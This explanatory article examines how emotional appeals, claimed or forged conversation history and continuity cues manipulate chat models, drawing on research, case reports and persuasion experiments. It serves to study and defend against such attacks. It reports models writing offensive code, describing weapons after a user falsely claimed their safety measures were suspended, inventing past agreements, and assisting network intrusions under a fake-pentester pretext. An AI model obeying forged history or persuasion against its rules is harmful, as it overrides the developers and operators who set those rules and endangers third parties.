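# Emotional framing, false conversation history and continuity cues in attacks on chat models

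## How a chat model reads a conversation, and the three tactics

Emotional framing, false conversation history and continuity cues are ways of getting a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to do something its instructions or training rule out. All three use ordinary language. An attacker may write in apparent despair, claim or fabricate an earlier agreement, or present the forbidden request as the last step of a job already under way. Con artists use the same tactics on people, which security specialists call social engineering. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reported that the most effective real-world attacks on AI agents (programs that browse and act on a user's behalf) increasingly resemble social engineering.

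Unlike a shop clerk who is told "you promised me this yesterday," a chat model has no memory of the day before to check the claim against, because of how it receives a conversation.

### One text, sent again at every turn

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on dialogues, so that it answers a request instead of extending it. They also train it to decline some requests, such as for help building a weapon, which is called refusal training. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that a conversation is still a single sequence of tokens even after this training.

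The chat template is a set of markers that divide the model's input into messages and label each with a role. System messages contain the application developer's standing instructions. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages are the model's own replies, and tool messages bring in outside material such as a web page or a database result. At the end, the template adds a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

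A chat model retains nothing between calls, so it must receive the whole conversation each time it replies. Suppose an online shop's assistant has a rule in its system message never to refund a purchase after 30 days. A customer asks about delivery times, gets an answer, and then asks for a refund on a kettle bought 45 days ago. To get a reply to the second question, the shop's application sends the model the rule, the delivery question, the answer to it, and the refund request. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide *Conversation state*, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tells developers in *Using the Messages API* to send the full history each time. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, but the model still works from a record that another system supplies, and OpenAI still bills the earlier turns as input.

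The sequence contains no proof of who wrote any part of it. The application assigns the role labels and can label text as it likes. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, gives developers the same freedom. Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject a prefill, which is an unfinished assistant message placed last in the input for the model to complete, but they still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

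In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of access. A developer who calls a model through its programming interface supplies the history and can therefore write it, while a customer who types into a chat window controls only the newest message. They studied a weakness that arises because the history and the newest message end up in the same sequence, and models of the time identified the history more by its meaning than by strict adherence to the template. Text inside a user message could therefore pass for earlier conversation if it was laid out like a transcript.

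### Ranking the messages

If a model gave equal weight to every instruction in its input, any customer could override the shop's 30-day rule by stating a different one. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that this lack of ranking underlies most attacks on language models. To fix this, they trained a model to give system messages more authority than user messages, and user messages more authority than tool results, an approach now common in commercial models.

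Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on two kinds of constructed example. In the first, the lower-ranking instructions are compatible with the higher ones, as when the shop's customer asks for answers in Spanish. The researchers split a compound request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. In the second, the lower-ranking instructions conflict with the higher ones, and the researchers trained the model to answer as it would have without the lower-ranking text, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue. They tried to avoid teaching over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but still found some in the trained model.

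There is less agreement about where the model's own earlier messages rank in this order. Wallace and colleagues placed them between user messages and tool results. In *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for hierarchy-following, conversation history ranks below the user's current message and above tool outputs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives assistant and tool messages no authority by default. Under all three rankings, an earlier assistant message that promised a refund could not override the shop's rule.

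But a record of a promise is a report of what has already happened, not an instruction, and a ranking of instructions does not settle which reports the model should accept. If the shop's rule read "no refunds after 30 days unless we have already agreed to one", an invented agreement would satisfy the rule rather than contradict it.

The hierarchy is also a trained tendency, and no barrier in the software enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that training and labelling add the distinction between instruction and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". How well the tendency holds under attack has to be tested.

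### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack exploit these weaknesses, and they differ in whose wishes the attacker overrides. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) point out in *When AI Meets the Web* that a jailbreak involves two parties, the user and the company that provides the model. Prompt injection adds a third, the application's developer. In this attack, a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, against the wishes of that developer or the user.

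Prompt injection is direct when the person using the application types the text, and indirect when the model reads the text in other material, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into a late refund has carried out a direct prompt injection. This counts as prompt injection because the shop, rather than the model's developer, set the refund rule. If the customer instead posted a product review containing an order to approve all refunds, and the assistant obeyed it while looking up the product for someone else, the injection would be indirect. A customer who used the shop's chat window to extract instructions for a weapon, which the developer trained the model to refuse, would be attempting a jailbreak.

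Definitions of prompt injection vary. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI uses the term only for instructions from someone other than the user or the AI, which excludes direct injection, where the instructions come from the user. The wider sense is more useful here because the same persuasive wording can come from a customer or a web page.

### The refund request in six versions

In the plain version, the customer says the kettle is 45 days old and asks for a refund. The model's input contains the system message with the rule, any earlier conversation that really took place, and this new user message. The correct answer is no, both here and in every version that follows.

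Now the customer adds that a parent has just died, that the funeral has taken all the family's savings, and that the assistant is the only one left to turn to. This is emotional framing, which is wording around a request that expresses or appeals to distress, guilt, affection, fear or urgency. Only the content of the final user message changes, while the roles, the number of messages and the rule stay the same. OpenAI's *Model Spec* anticipates such appeals and directs that a moral argument in a lower-ranking message, including a warning that thousands will die, should not alter how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule. The definition applies whether or not the customer is sincere. A customer in real grief might write exactly the same message, so a defence that treated distress itself as a sign of attack would fail people who deserve a kind answer, even if their request has to be refused.

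In the next version the customer drops the grief and writes that the assistant agreed to this refund last week. This is a claimed history, a false statement in the attacker's own words that an earlier exchange or agreement took place. The structure of the input is again unchanged, and the false statement appears under the user's label, so a careful reader could treat it as one side's account. But the model cannot refute it from the input alone. The earlier chat may have taken place in another session, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, so a promise could have been made even if the record doesn't show it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

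A forged turn is text that the model receives as an earlier message, often its own, although that message was never sent. For example, the input might include a forged assistant message agreeing to refund the kettle, while the customer's newest message may only ask when the money will arrive. A filter that examined only the newest message would find nothing wrong. One way to forge a turn is to write to the conversation record directly, which some websites allow. Kaya and colleagues found that 8 of 17 chatbot plugins accepted a history sent from the visitor's browser without checking it. The other way is to include an imitation transcript in a message, which Wei and colleagues studied. This resembles claimed history because the application labels the entire text as the user's, but it counts as a forged turn because the model processes part of the message as earlier conversation.

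The combined version uses all three tactics. The record contains a forged promise, and the customer's message describes the funeral and ends by asking the assistant to go ahead and finish the refund as agreed. That closing phrase is a continuity cue, wording that presents a new request as the continuation of something already begun or agreed. It makes a decision look like a formality. A cue can also appear alone, with no false statement about the past beyond what a word like "finish" implies, and it can follow a real conversation. It is reasonable for models to respond to such wording, because every conversation of more than one turn depends on it. When it is hard to tell a follow-up from a change of subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. The combined request changes both the record and the newest message, so if the assistant pays out,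 we can't tell from the result alone which tactic was responsible.

For contrast, the last customer sends the plain request followed by a meaningless string of characters. A program found the string by trying many variants and keeping those that made a refund more likely. This is a technical adversarial prompt, an attack that relies on optimised strings, encodings or formatting rather than on meaning a person would find persuasive. Like the emotional version, it adds text to one user message and changes nothing else in the model's input. However, a human clerk who read both messages might waver over the funeral but would take the string for a typing error.

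Other researchers define these categories differently, which affects how their figures compare. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, one of which covers persuasion. Within that family, emotional appeals, reciprocity and commitment share a single category. One variation in this category is Repeated Request, in which the attacker claims the model has fulfilled the same request before. Urgency has its own category. A success rate for the paper's emotional category could therefore include claimed history and leave out a good deal of emotional framing as defined here.

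### Measuring whether a tactic works

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides achieved the attacker's goal. The judge may be a person, another language model or a mechanical check. A mechanical check is enough for the shop, since the assistant either issues the refund or does not. Harmful advice is harder to score because the judge has to decide whether a hedged or inaccurate answer counts as a success.

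A success rate means little without a control condition, which is the same test with the tactic removed. Suppose emotional pleas get a refund in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. If plain requests also succeed 12 times in 200, the emotion contributed nothing and the assistant is bad at applying its rule. If plain requests succeed only 4 times in 200, or 2%, the pleas may have had an effect, though with counts this small, chance could explain part of the gap. A good control also matches the attack in everything except the feature under study. An emotional plea is longer than a plain request, so a neutral message of equal length makes a better comparison. For a forged promise, a good control is a forged turn about something else, which separates the effect of the promise from the effect of extra history.

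In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) added forged text to harmful requests. The text argued for compliance in the style of the target model's own step-by-step reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. As a well-matched control, the researchers had another model rephrase each forgery to remove that style but keep the argument, and success fell to 10%. The drop suggests that the style, rather than the argument, made the difference. Another of their comparisons is less controlled, because the low success rates they cite for standard jailbreaks come from the tested models' official documentation, not from the same experiment.

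That fall from 61% to 10% is a drop of 51 percentage points, or about 84% of the original rate. Absolute and relative changes can leave very different impressions. In the shop, a rise from 2% to 6% triples the success rate but adds only four refunds per hundred attempts. A rise from 30% to 60% only doubles the rate but adds thirty. Kaya and colleagues report both kinds of figure. They found that forged histories made attackers three to eight times as able to elicit unintended behaviour. In absolute terms, injected prompts triggered unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of cases when the chatbot failed to keep the roles apart, against 0–25% when it kept them apart. The absolute rates give a shop owner an idea of how often to expect trouble. The multiple depends heavily on the starting rate and can't be calculated when that rate is zero.

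Evidence about the three tactics comes from case reports, controlled experiments and attack benchmarks. A case report shows that an attack happened, or can happen, against a real system. It doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, because people seldom publish their failures, and it rarely isolates a cause. Controlled experiments change one feature at a time, so researchers can attribute an effect to that feature, but only for the models, wordings and tasks they chose. An attack benchmark uses a fixed set of requests, such as the 313 in StrongREJECT, which Ye and colleagues used, so researchers can compare attacks or models. Many attacks in these tests combine several tactics, and a high score doesn't show which of them made the attack succeed.

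Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate which role the model was internally assigning to each piece of text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this measure of role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This relationship was detectable before the model began its reply, and it can support an explanation of why attacks succeed. It remains a correlation, however, unless researchers also intervene on the supposed cause, as the rewording experiment did for style. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers generally have only for models whose weights are public.

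## Case reports and observations from real use

All three tactics appear together in a preprint that Sree Rahul Mukkavalli posted in April 2026 on Zenodo, an open research repository. Mukkavalli called the combination "Affective Prompt Injection via False Context Priming", where "affective" refers to the emotional language and "false context priming" to the invented history that prepares the model for what follows.

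The attacker first fabricates a session history, then sends emotionally heightened messages, and then presents the request as a continuation of the supposed project. The payload, the part that asks for the forbidden output, comes last and is encoded so that a keyword filter will not match it. Mukkavalli calls the effect "compliance drift", a gradual weakening of the model's refusals from one turn to the next.

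Mukkavalli ran the main tests on two models, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemma3:1b, through Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Both eventually wrote code for an offensive security framework, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems. Further case studies on Qwen2.5:7b, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek R1 had similar results.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a failure Mukkavalli calls thinking-layer override, the reasoning included a safety objection, but the model complied anyway in its final answer. A developer who monitored only the reasoning could have mistaken this for a refusal.

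In the other failure, confabulatory context fabrication, the model made up a project history that fitted the attacker's false premise. In the shop, the customer would claim that the assistant had agreed to the refund last week, and the assistant would reply with the date and terms of the agreement. The application would then send that reply back at the next turn as a genuine assistant message. The customer would have a record of the assistant confirming the promise, without having to forge one.

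Neither observation identifies the tactic responsible. In the abstract, Mukkavalli gives no success rate and describes no control condition. Gemma3:1b has only about a billion parameters and might have written the code in response to a plain request. The full attack also combines social tactics with an encoded payload, and Mukkavalli confirmed separately that the encoding got past keyword filters, so the attack's success can't be credited to either. Mukkavalli argues that results on five models strengthen the case for a common structural cause, but leaves systematic evaluation to future work.

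### Gaslighting a chat model

Gaslighting means manipulating people until they doubt their own memory or judgement. In 2025 the German psychologist Luke Bölling applied the idea to chat models in a method he called the *Librarian Bully Attack*. He cast the model as an obsolete exhibit in an imagined future, studied by a historian with special access. He kept the conversation hypothetical and repeatedly belittled the model's knowledge as outdated, which made its safety rules seem outdated too.

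Bölling reported success with GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and wrote that the approach "consistently works across all major models". He published redacted screenshots as evidence but did not say how many attempts failed.

Journalists at heise online, a German technology site, examined his prompts and tried the method themselves, with less uniform results (*New LLM jailbreak*). ChatGPT-4 repeatedly refused to explain how to make an incendiary weapon, or pointed out what the user was trying to do. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave hypothetical, incomplete answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but complied after the user reminded it that its safety measures had just been suspended, and then described the production of chemical weapons. The journalists could not verify that information. The sources Claude named were real, but the quotations it attributed to them seemed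 to be invented.

The user reminded Claude that the safety measures had been suspended, but nobody with any authority had suspended them. The user had only said so within the fictional scenario. A model can't check a customer's claim about last week's chat, but here the claimed history changed Claude's answer even though the whole exchange was in the model's input.

Why Bölling's results were more consistent than heise online's is unclear. The journalists tested an older Gemini model than he did and did not report how many attempts they made with each model. A refusal by ChatGPT-4 could reflect better training, a recent fix or chance. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

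In Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks* (May 2026), a tester at the AI security company recounts a conversation of about 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tester praised the model lavishly and repeatedly made the false claim that parts of its replies had not appeared on the screen. The conversation record contained those replies, but not what the screen displayed. In its visible reasoning, Claude treated a hidden filter as a plausible explanation. It then produced longer and more harmful text to test where the filter was, and finally gave instructions for an explosive that the tester had never asked for by name.

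The praise counts as emotional framing because it appeals to affection. The false claim resembles a claimed history, but it denies an event instead of inventing one. The tester also applied mild urgency by offering to give up time for the conversation and later hinting at having to leave. This nearly backfired because Claude was reluctant to let the tester miss another commitment.

Mindgard blames passages about Claude deserving respectful treatment in its constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. Mindgard reports no test of this explanation, such as repeating the conversation without the praise. The false claims about missing text might have been enough on their own, since they gave the model a reason to keep producing more text.

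In both of these cases the conversation record was genuine. Petersson (2025) instead inserted forged tool calls that made it look as if the models had already sent emails to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some of the models' answers to follow-up questions were alarming. Petersson was unsure what to make of them, because some of the models were clearly playing a role and might not have done anything harmful outside it, so the transcripts are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real email account.

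### Intruders who posed as testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got past Claude's training against harmful behaviour by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convincing Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing.

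A false claim to be doing authorized penetration testing is hard for a model to detect because the honest version looks almost identical. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and the testers run the same scans and try the same stolen passwords as a criminal would. A contract with the network's owner makes the work legitimate, but the model's input contains no proof that the contract exists. The pretext resembles a claimed history because it relies on an agreement that someone supposedly made earlier, although with a client rather than with the model.

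The operators also used a second method, which makes the first difficult to judge. Their software split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It tracked the operation and carried results between sessions. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work this way, while people approved the main steps.

Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" to getting Claude involved. Its investigators had access to the activity, so their judgement deserves some weight. But the company didn't publish the wording of the pretext or how often Claude refused, and a group that only split up the tasks, without the role-play, might also have succeeded. The pretext also gave the hackers only limited time, because the sustained activity eventually triggered detection and Anthropic banned the accounts.

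Outside researchers soon disputed Anthropic's claim that the hackers had used Claude Code for an unprecedented automated attack, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. The false job description was not their main concern, but it is equally hard to check from outside because Anthropic's report included no code, network records or conversation transcripts from the campaign.

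Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes misusers who got past Claude's objections in ways that did not require an emotional appeal or a false history. A Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude score the staff's articles for political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants in material meant to provoke security action against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

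Several groups built continuity into their tools. One Chinese-speaking hacking group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each new session with Claude could continue an ongoing campaign. An influence operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used a file to restate its mission in hundreds of sessions. Like a continuity cue in a single request, these files presented each new task as part of work already under way. The campaigns they described were real, however, and Anthropic does not report whether the files made Claude refuse less often.

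One extortionist in the same collection claimed that two of the companies they had broken into had also paid them legitimate bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. If the claim is true, even checking someone's professional record would not reliably distinguish a tester from an intruder.

### Which attempts become reports

Nearly all of these cases became public because an attack worked, at least in part, so the number of accounts of each type of attack doesn't show how often it succeeds. Suppose people try an emotional plea 50,000 times and it works once in 500 attempts, while they try a forged history 100 times and it works half the time. If everyone who succeeds writes about it, there will be 100 accounts of successful pleas and 50 of successful forgeries, even though a forgery is 250 times as likely to succeed.

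In *LLM red teamers*, Dolan (April 2025) reported on a *PLOS One* study of people who attack chat models out of curiosity. The researchers catalogued 35 jailbreak techniques. The catalogue helps defenders decide what to test, but it does not rank the techniques by how often they work.

Selection also happens within a single case, because a tester who changes approach after every refusal and publishes the conversation that worked is reporting the best of many attempts. Mindgard's tester describes working flexibly and from several angles. The same article cites an experiment by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which only two of ten leading models, including Claude, resisted helping to plan school shootings. That result is compatible with Mindgard's, since a model can refuse nearly everyone and still comply with one persistent expert. Mindgard sells the kind of testing that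 the article recommends, so it has a reason to publicise dramatic failures.

A model developer's threat reports leave out attempts that fail immediately and successes that nobody detects. If Claude had rejected the tester story at once, for example, there would have been no espionage campaign to describe. Omitting such failures makes the pretext look more effective than it is, while omitting undetected successes makes it look less effective. Nobody outside the company can tell which omission is larger. Anthropic states that it chose its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical of misuse.

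*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. It found, for example, that 69% of the actors used Claude to develop tools such as malware. But ATT&CK classifies what attackers do to their targets, so classifying a larger sample this way doesn't show how many of the actors lied to Claude about their jobs, or how often the lie helped.

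A few investigators publish failures alongside successes, as heise online did with ChatGPT-4. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, file storage and control of a computer. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some making benign requests and others looking for weaknesses. The paper lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. These are counts of findings, not attempts, so ten out of sixteen is not an attack success rate.

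### Chatbots on public websites

Kaya and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting with a list of websites instead of a list of successful attacks. They studied the chatbots that small businesses and organisations add to their sites with plugins. They searched the marketplace for WordPress, the most common system for building websites, and found 116 candidates. They kept seven after excluding those that had few users, did not use a language model or could not be tested, then added ten commercial plugins that work on any site.

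Each plugin leaves recognisable text in the code of a web page. The team searched for that text in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from 38.3 million domains, and found it on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 there were 17,474. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered questions. Many of the others had run out of credit with the company that supplied the model.

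Some plugins stored the conversation between turns on a server, and others used a storage service run by the model's developer. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, stored it in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new question. These were the plugins that accepted an unchecked history, so a visitor could forge an assistant message by editing the request. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which have the highest priority in the instruction hierarchy.

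The plugins' dashboards did not show the forged messages, so a site owner who reviewed the logs would have seen no sign of forgery. A lack of complaints from owners is therefore poor evidence that nobody exploited the flaw.

To test whether forged messages worked on real sites, Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the system message from 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used the most popular plugin. A plain request succeeded 1% of the time, a forged system message 56%, and a forged assistant message 55%. Overall, they obtained the system message at 219 sites (73%). The forged messages also contained instructions to reveal the text, which the plain request did not, so some of the increase may come from those instructions rather than from the forgery.

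The researchers separated the two in a simulated shop that sold water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and placed the same hostile instructions either in a forged assistant message or in the user's own message. The attacker wanted the chatbot to reveal its system message, write computer code, or send a malicious link to the company's staff through a notification tool. The simulated shop used three versions of the system message. The first was permissive, the second told the chatbot to stay within its role, and the third also banned coding. The researchers ran every combination ten times per model, with these average success rates:

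| Attacker's goal | Location of the instructions | Permissive | Stay in role | Coding banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system message | Forged assistant message | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| | User's message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Write code | Forged assistant message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| | User's message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Forged assistant message | 48% | 67% | 71% |
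| | User's message | 37% | 38% | 37% |

The forged message succeeded more often in every column. Under the permissive system message, it got models to write code about six times as often, within the researchers' overall range of three to eight. Their summary success rates, 25–100% with the roles mixed up and 0–25% with them kept apart, don't hold for every combination. When the system message banned coding, forged assistant messages never got the OpenAI or Anthropic models to write code, so the 15% in the table comes entirely from Google's Gemini models.

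Stricter system messages did not protect the notification tool, and attacks using forged messages succeeded more often. The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool when the instructions came from the user, but always did when they came in a forged assistant message. All three Gemini models misused it every time or nearly every time, wherever the instructions were.

The forged turns in these experiments announced a change of role or new instructions for the tool, as if a technician were working on the chatbot. They did not promise anything or appeal to anyone's feelings. Kaya and colleagues drafted five versions for each goal and kept the one that worked best in early trials. The results are good evidence that a false instruction works better when it appears under a trusted label, but much weaker evidence about the effect of an invented agreement, such as the forged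 promise to refund a kettle.

An attacker could also get text to some of these chatbots without altering the conversation history. Fifteen of the plugins could collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, without distinguishing the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. In a sample of 100 online shops, the researchers found 13 whose chatbots repeated details from reviews. They posted no malicious reviews, so they measured how many shops were exposed to indirect prompt injection but not how many attacks would succeed.

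In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight vulnerable plugins about the forged histories, and four replied within three days. By December the makers of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation record to their own servers, the first remedy the researchers recommend. They had also tightened the plugin's standard system messages, which now prohibited coding. The researchers suspect they did this because users had reported abuse, which would mean that people were already hijacking these chatbots in practice.

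The makers of the second most popular plugin, which was on about 3,400 websites by April 2025, acknowledged the flaw but replied that some customers' workflows depended on being able to change earlier messages. They left the flaw in place but made the plugin log a warning when it detects a forged message.

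## Controlled experiments on persuasion and earlier commitments

In their simulated shop, Kaya and colleagues kept the hostile instructions the same and changed which message contained them. To measure persuasion, a researcher has to keep the request the same and change the appeal around it. Social psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1960s, and in 2026 two research projects adapted those designs for chat models. One tested seven kinds of persuasion. The other gave models a large request, which they usually refused, and then a smaller one. The two projects' results conflict on whether an earlier exchange makes a model more willing to comply, which matters for any attack that relies on continuity.

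### Compliance techniques in people

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, describes seven principles of persuasion: authority (people defer to experts), commitment (they act consistently with what they have already agreed to), liking (they help those they like), reciprocity (they return favours), scarcity (they want what is about to run out), social proof (they copy others) and unity (they favour members of their own group). Liking, unity and scarcity overlap with emotional framing because they appeal to affection or create urgency. Commitment is closest to a continuity cue because it depends on something the target has already done.

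Two well-known techniques depend on the order of requests. The foot-in-the-door technique follows a small request with a larger one. A customer might first persuade the shop's assistant to waive a delivery charge, and then ask for the late refund. *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) demonstrated the effect in two experiments. In one, psychologists telephoned housewives in California with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards. Women who had taken the first call were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. In the other experiment, the effect also appeared when different people made the two requests.

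Later findings are less consistent. According to the literature review in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a paper on blood donation, the effect depends on people feeling free to refuse the first act and having no reason to agree except goodwill. Even then, some studies of commitment have failed to find it.

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The customer demands a refund and a year of free purchases, the assistant says no, and the customer then asks for the refund alone. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) introduced the technique in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, and a direct replication in 2021 found similarly high compliance. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that in the original field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request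 after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request.

The average effect across later studies is much smaller. Jordan cites correlations of 0.07 to 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a 30% chance of agreement to about 38%. The technique works best for good causes and when the same person makes both requests without a delay. An outrageous opening request can leave compliance lower than if the person had asked directly.

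### Seven principles in 126,000 conversations

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), including Cialdini, tested all seven principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Every conversation ended with a request for help making a regulated chemical. The researchers drew candidates from US government lists, tried each one in a pilot, and chose six that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so that compliance could rise or fall. The results therefore apply to requests near the edge of what a model will refuse, and may not carry over to requests that it always refuses.

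For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive message that used it and a control message of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran each combination of model, chemical, principle and message type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

Newer models often give partial answers, so the researchers rated compliance at three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance, naming ingredients but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and a substantive procedure with such details counted as full compliance. Another language model assigned the ratings, which correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people who checked a sample of 70 conversations. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, Dolan (2026) describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include partial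 answers.

The table gives the average compliance rates for all three models and six chemicals. The descriptions follow the examples that Meincke and colleagues published.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Unity | A close relative asked, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | +22 |
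| Social proof | The message added that students often look for such methods | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asked, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Scarcity | The message included a countdown to a system restart | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Liking | The message praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out notes by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | +7 |

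Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, a gain of 16 percentage points. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, and without it the average gain would be about 12 points.

The averages also hide large differences between individual cases. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about one of the chemicals 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% when it came from a sister. Both were characters in a short scene in the message, so the model had no evidence that either existed.

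With so many conversations, the averages are precise, but the researchers wrote only one pair of messages for each principle. Sending the same compliment thousands of times gives a good estimate of how well that compliment works, but little evidence about other compliments. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle.

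The control messages are good evidence of how much wording matters. They all asked the same models about the same six chemicals, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is wider than the gain from any of the principles.

In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question, and the models helped with it 47% of the time. They helped less often with the persuasive messages for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Each of those messages did better than its own control, so the appeal helped within its setting, but on these figures an attacker would have done better to drop the setting and just ask. The unity and authority messages, for example, both took place in a fictional scene with a chemistry student, and something about the scene may have made the models more cautious.

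The scarcity messages looked like data sent between computer programs, with the countdown as one line among many. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that they had to hide the time pressure this way because a newer model that notices a persuasion tactic will "rebel against it", and compliance drops sharply. In some conversations, the model's reasoning mentioned that the user was trying to flatter it. The published gains therefore come partly from messages that the researchers had adapted to avoid suspicion, and a more obvious appeal might have made the models less compliant.

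### A real earlier answer, and a claimed one

The commitment condition tested the effect of a real earlier answer. The model answered an easier question before receiving the harder one. The user did not lie about the past, and in the published example the second question did not refer to the first. This condition therefore did not test invented earlier agreements or continuity cues.

Jordan describes the treatment as "scripted prior compliance", which may mean that the researchers replayed a stored answer instead of collecting a new one in each conversation. They had done this with some opening turns in an earlier study. The conversation record would then be artificial, but the stored answer would still be to a question that models are willing to answer. An attacker who forges a turn can instead show the model agreeing to something it would have refused, and the 36-point gain doesn't measure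 how well that would work.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The control had no earlier exchange, so the model may have been staying consistent with its own answer, responding to the chemistry already in the conversation, or copying the form of a detailed reply. A control in which the model first answered an unrelated question would have helped separate these explanations. Automated attacks that escalate over many turns have much higher success rates, but they also search for wording that works.

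Only one of the published examples, the control for liking, includes a claimed history. In the persuasive message, the user praises the model's explanations. In the control, the user instead says they are getting in touch because the model has discussed such procedures before. This control had the lowest compliance of the 14 message types, at 19%.

That result does not support the idea that claiming an earlier discussion helps, and it hints that such a claim might be counterproductive. But the researchers did not compare the message with an otherwise identical one that left out the claim, so the low rate could have come from another part of the wording. The claim was also vague. A customer who tells the shop's assistant "we have talked about refunds before" asserts much less than one who says "you agreed to this refund last week".

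### Larger effects in an older model

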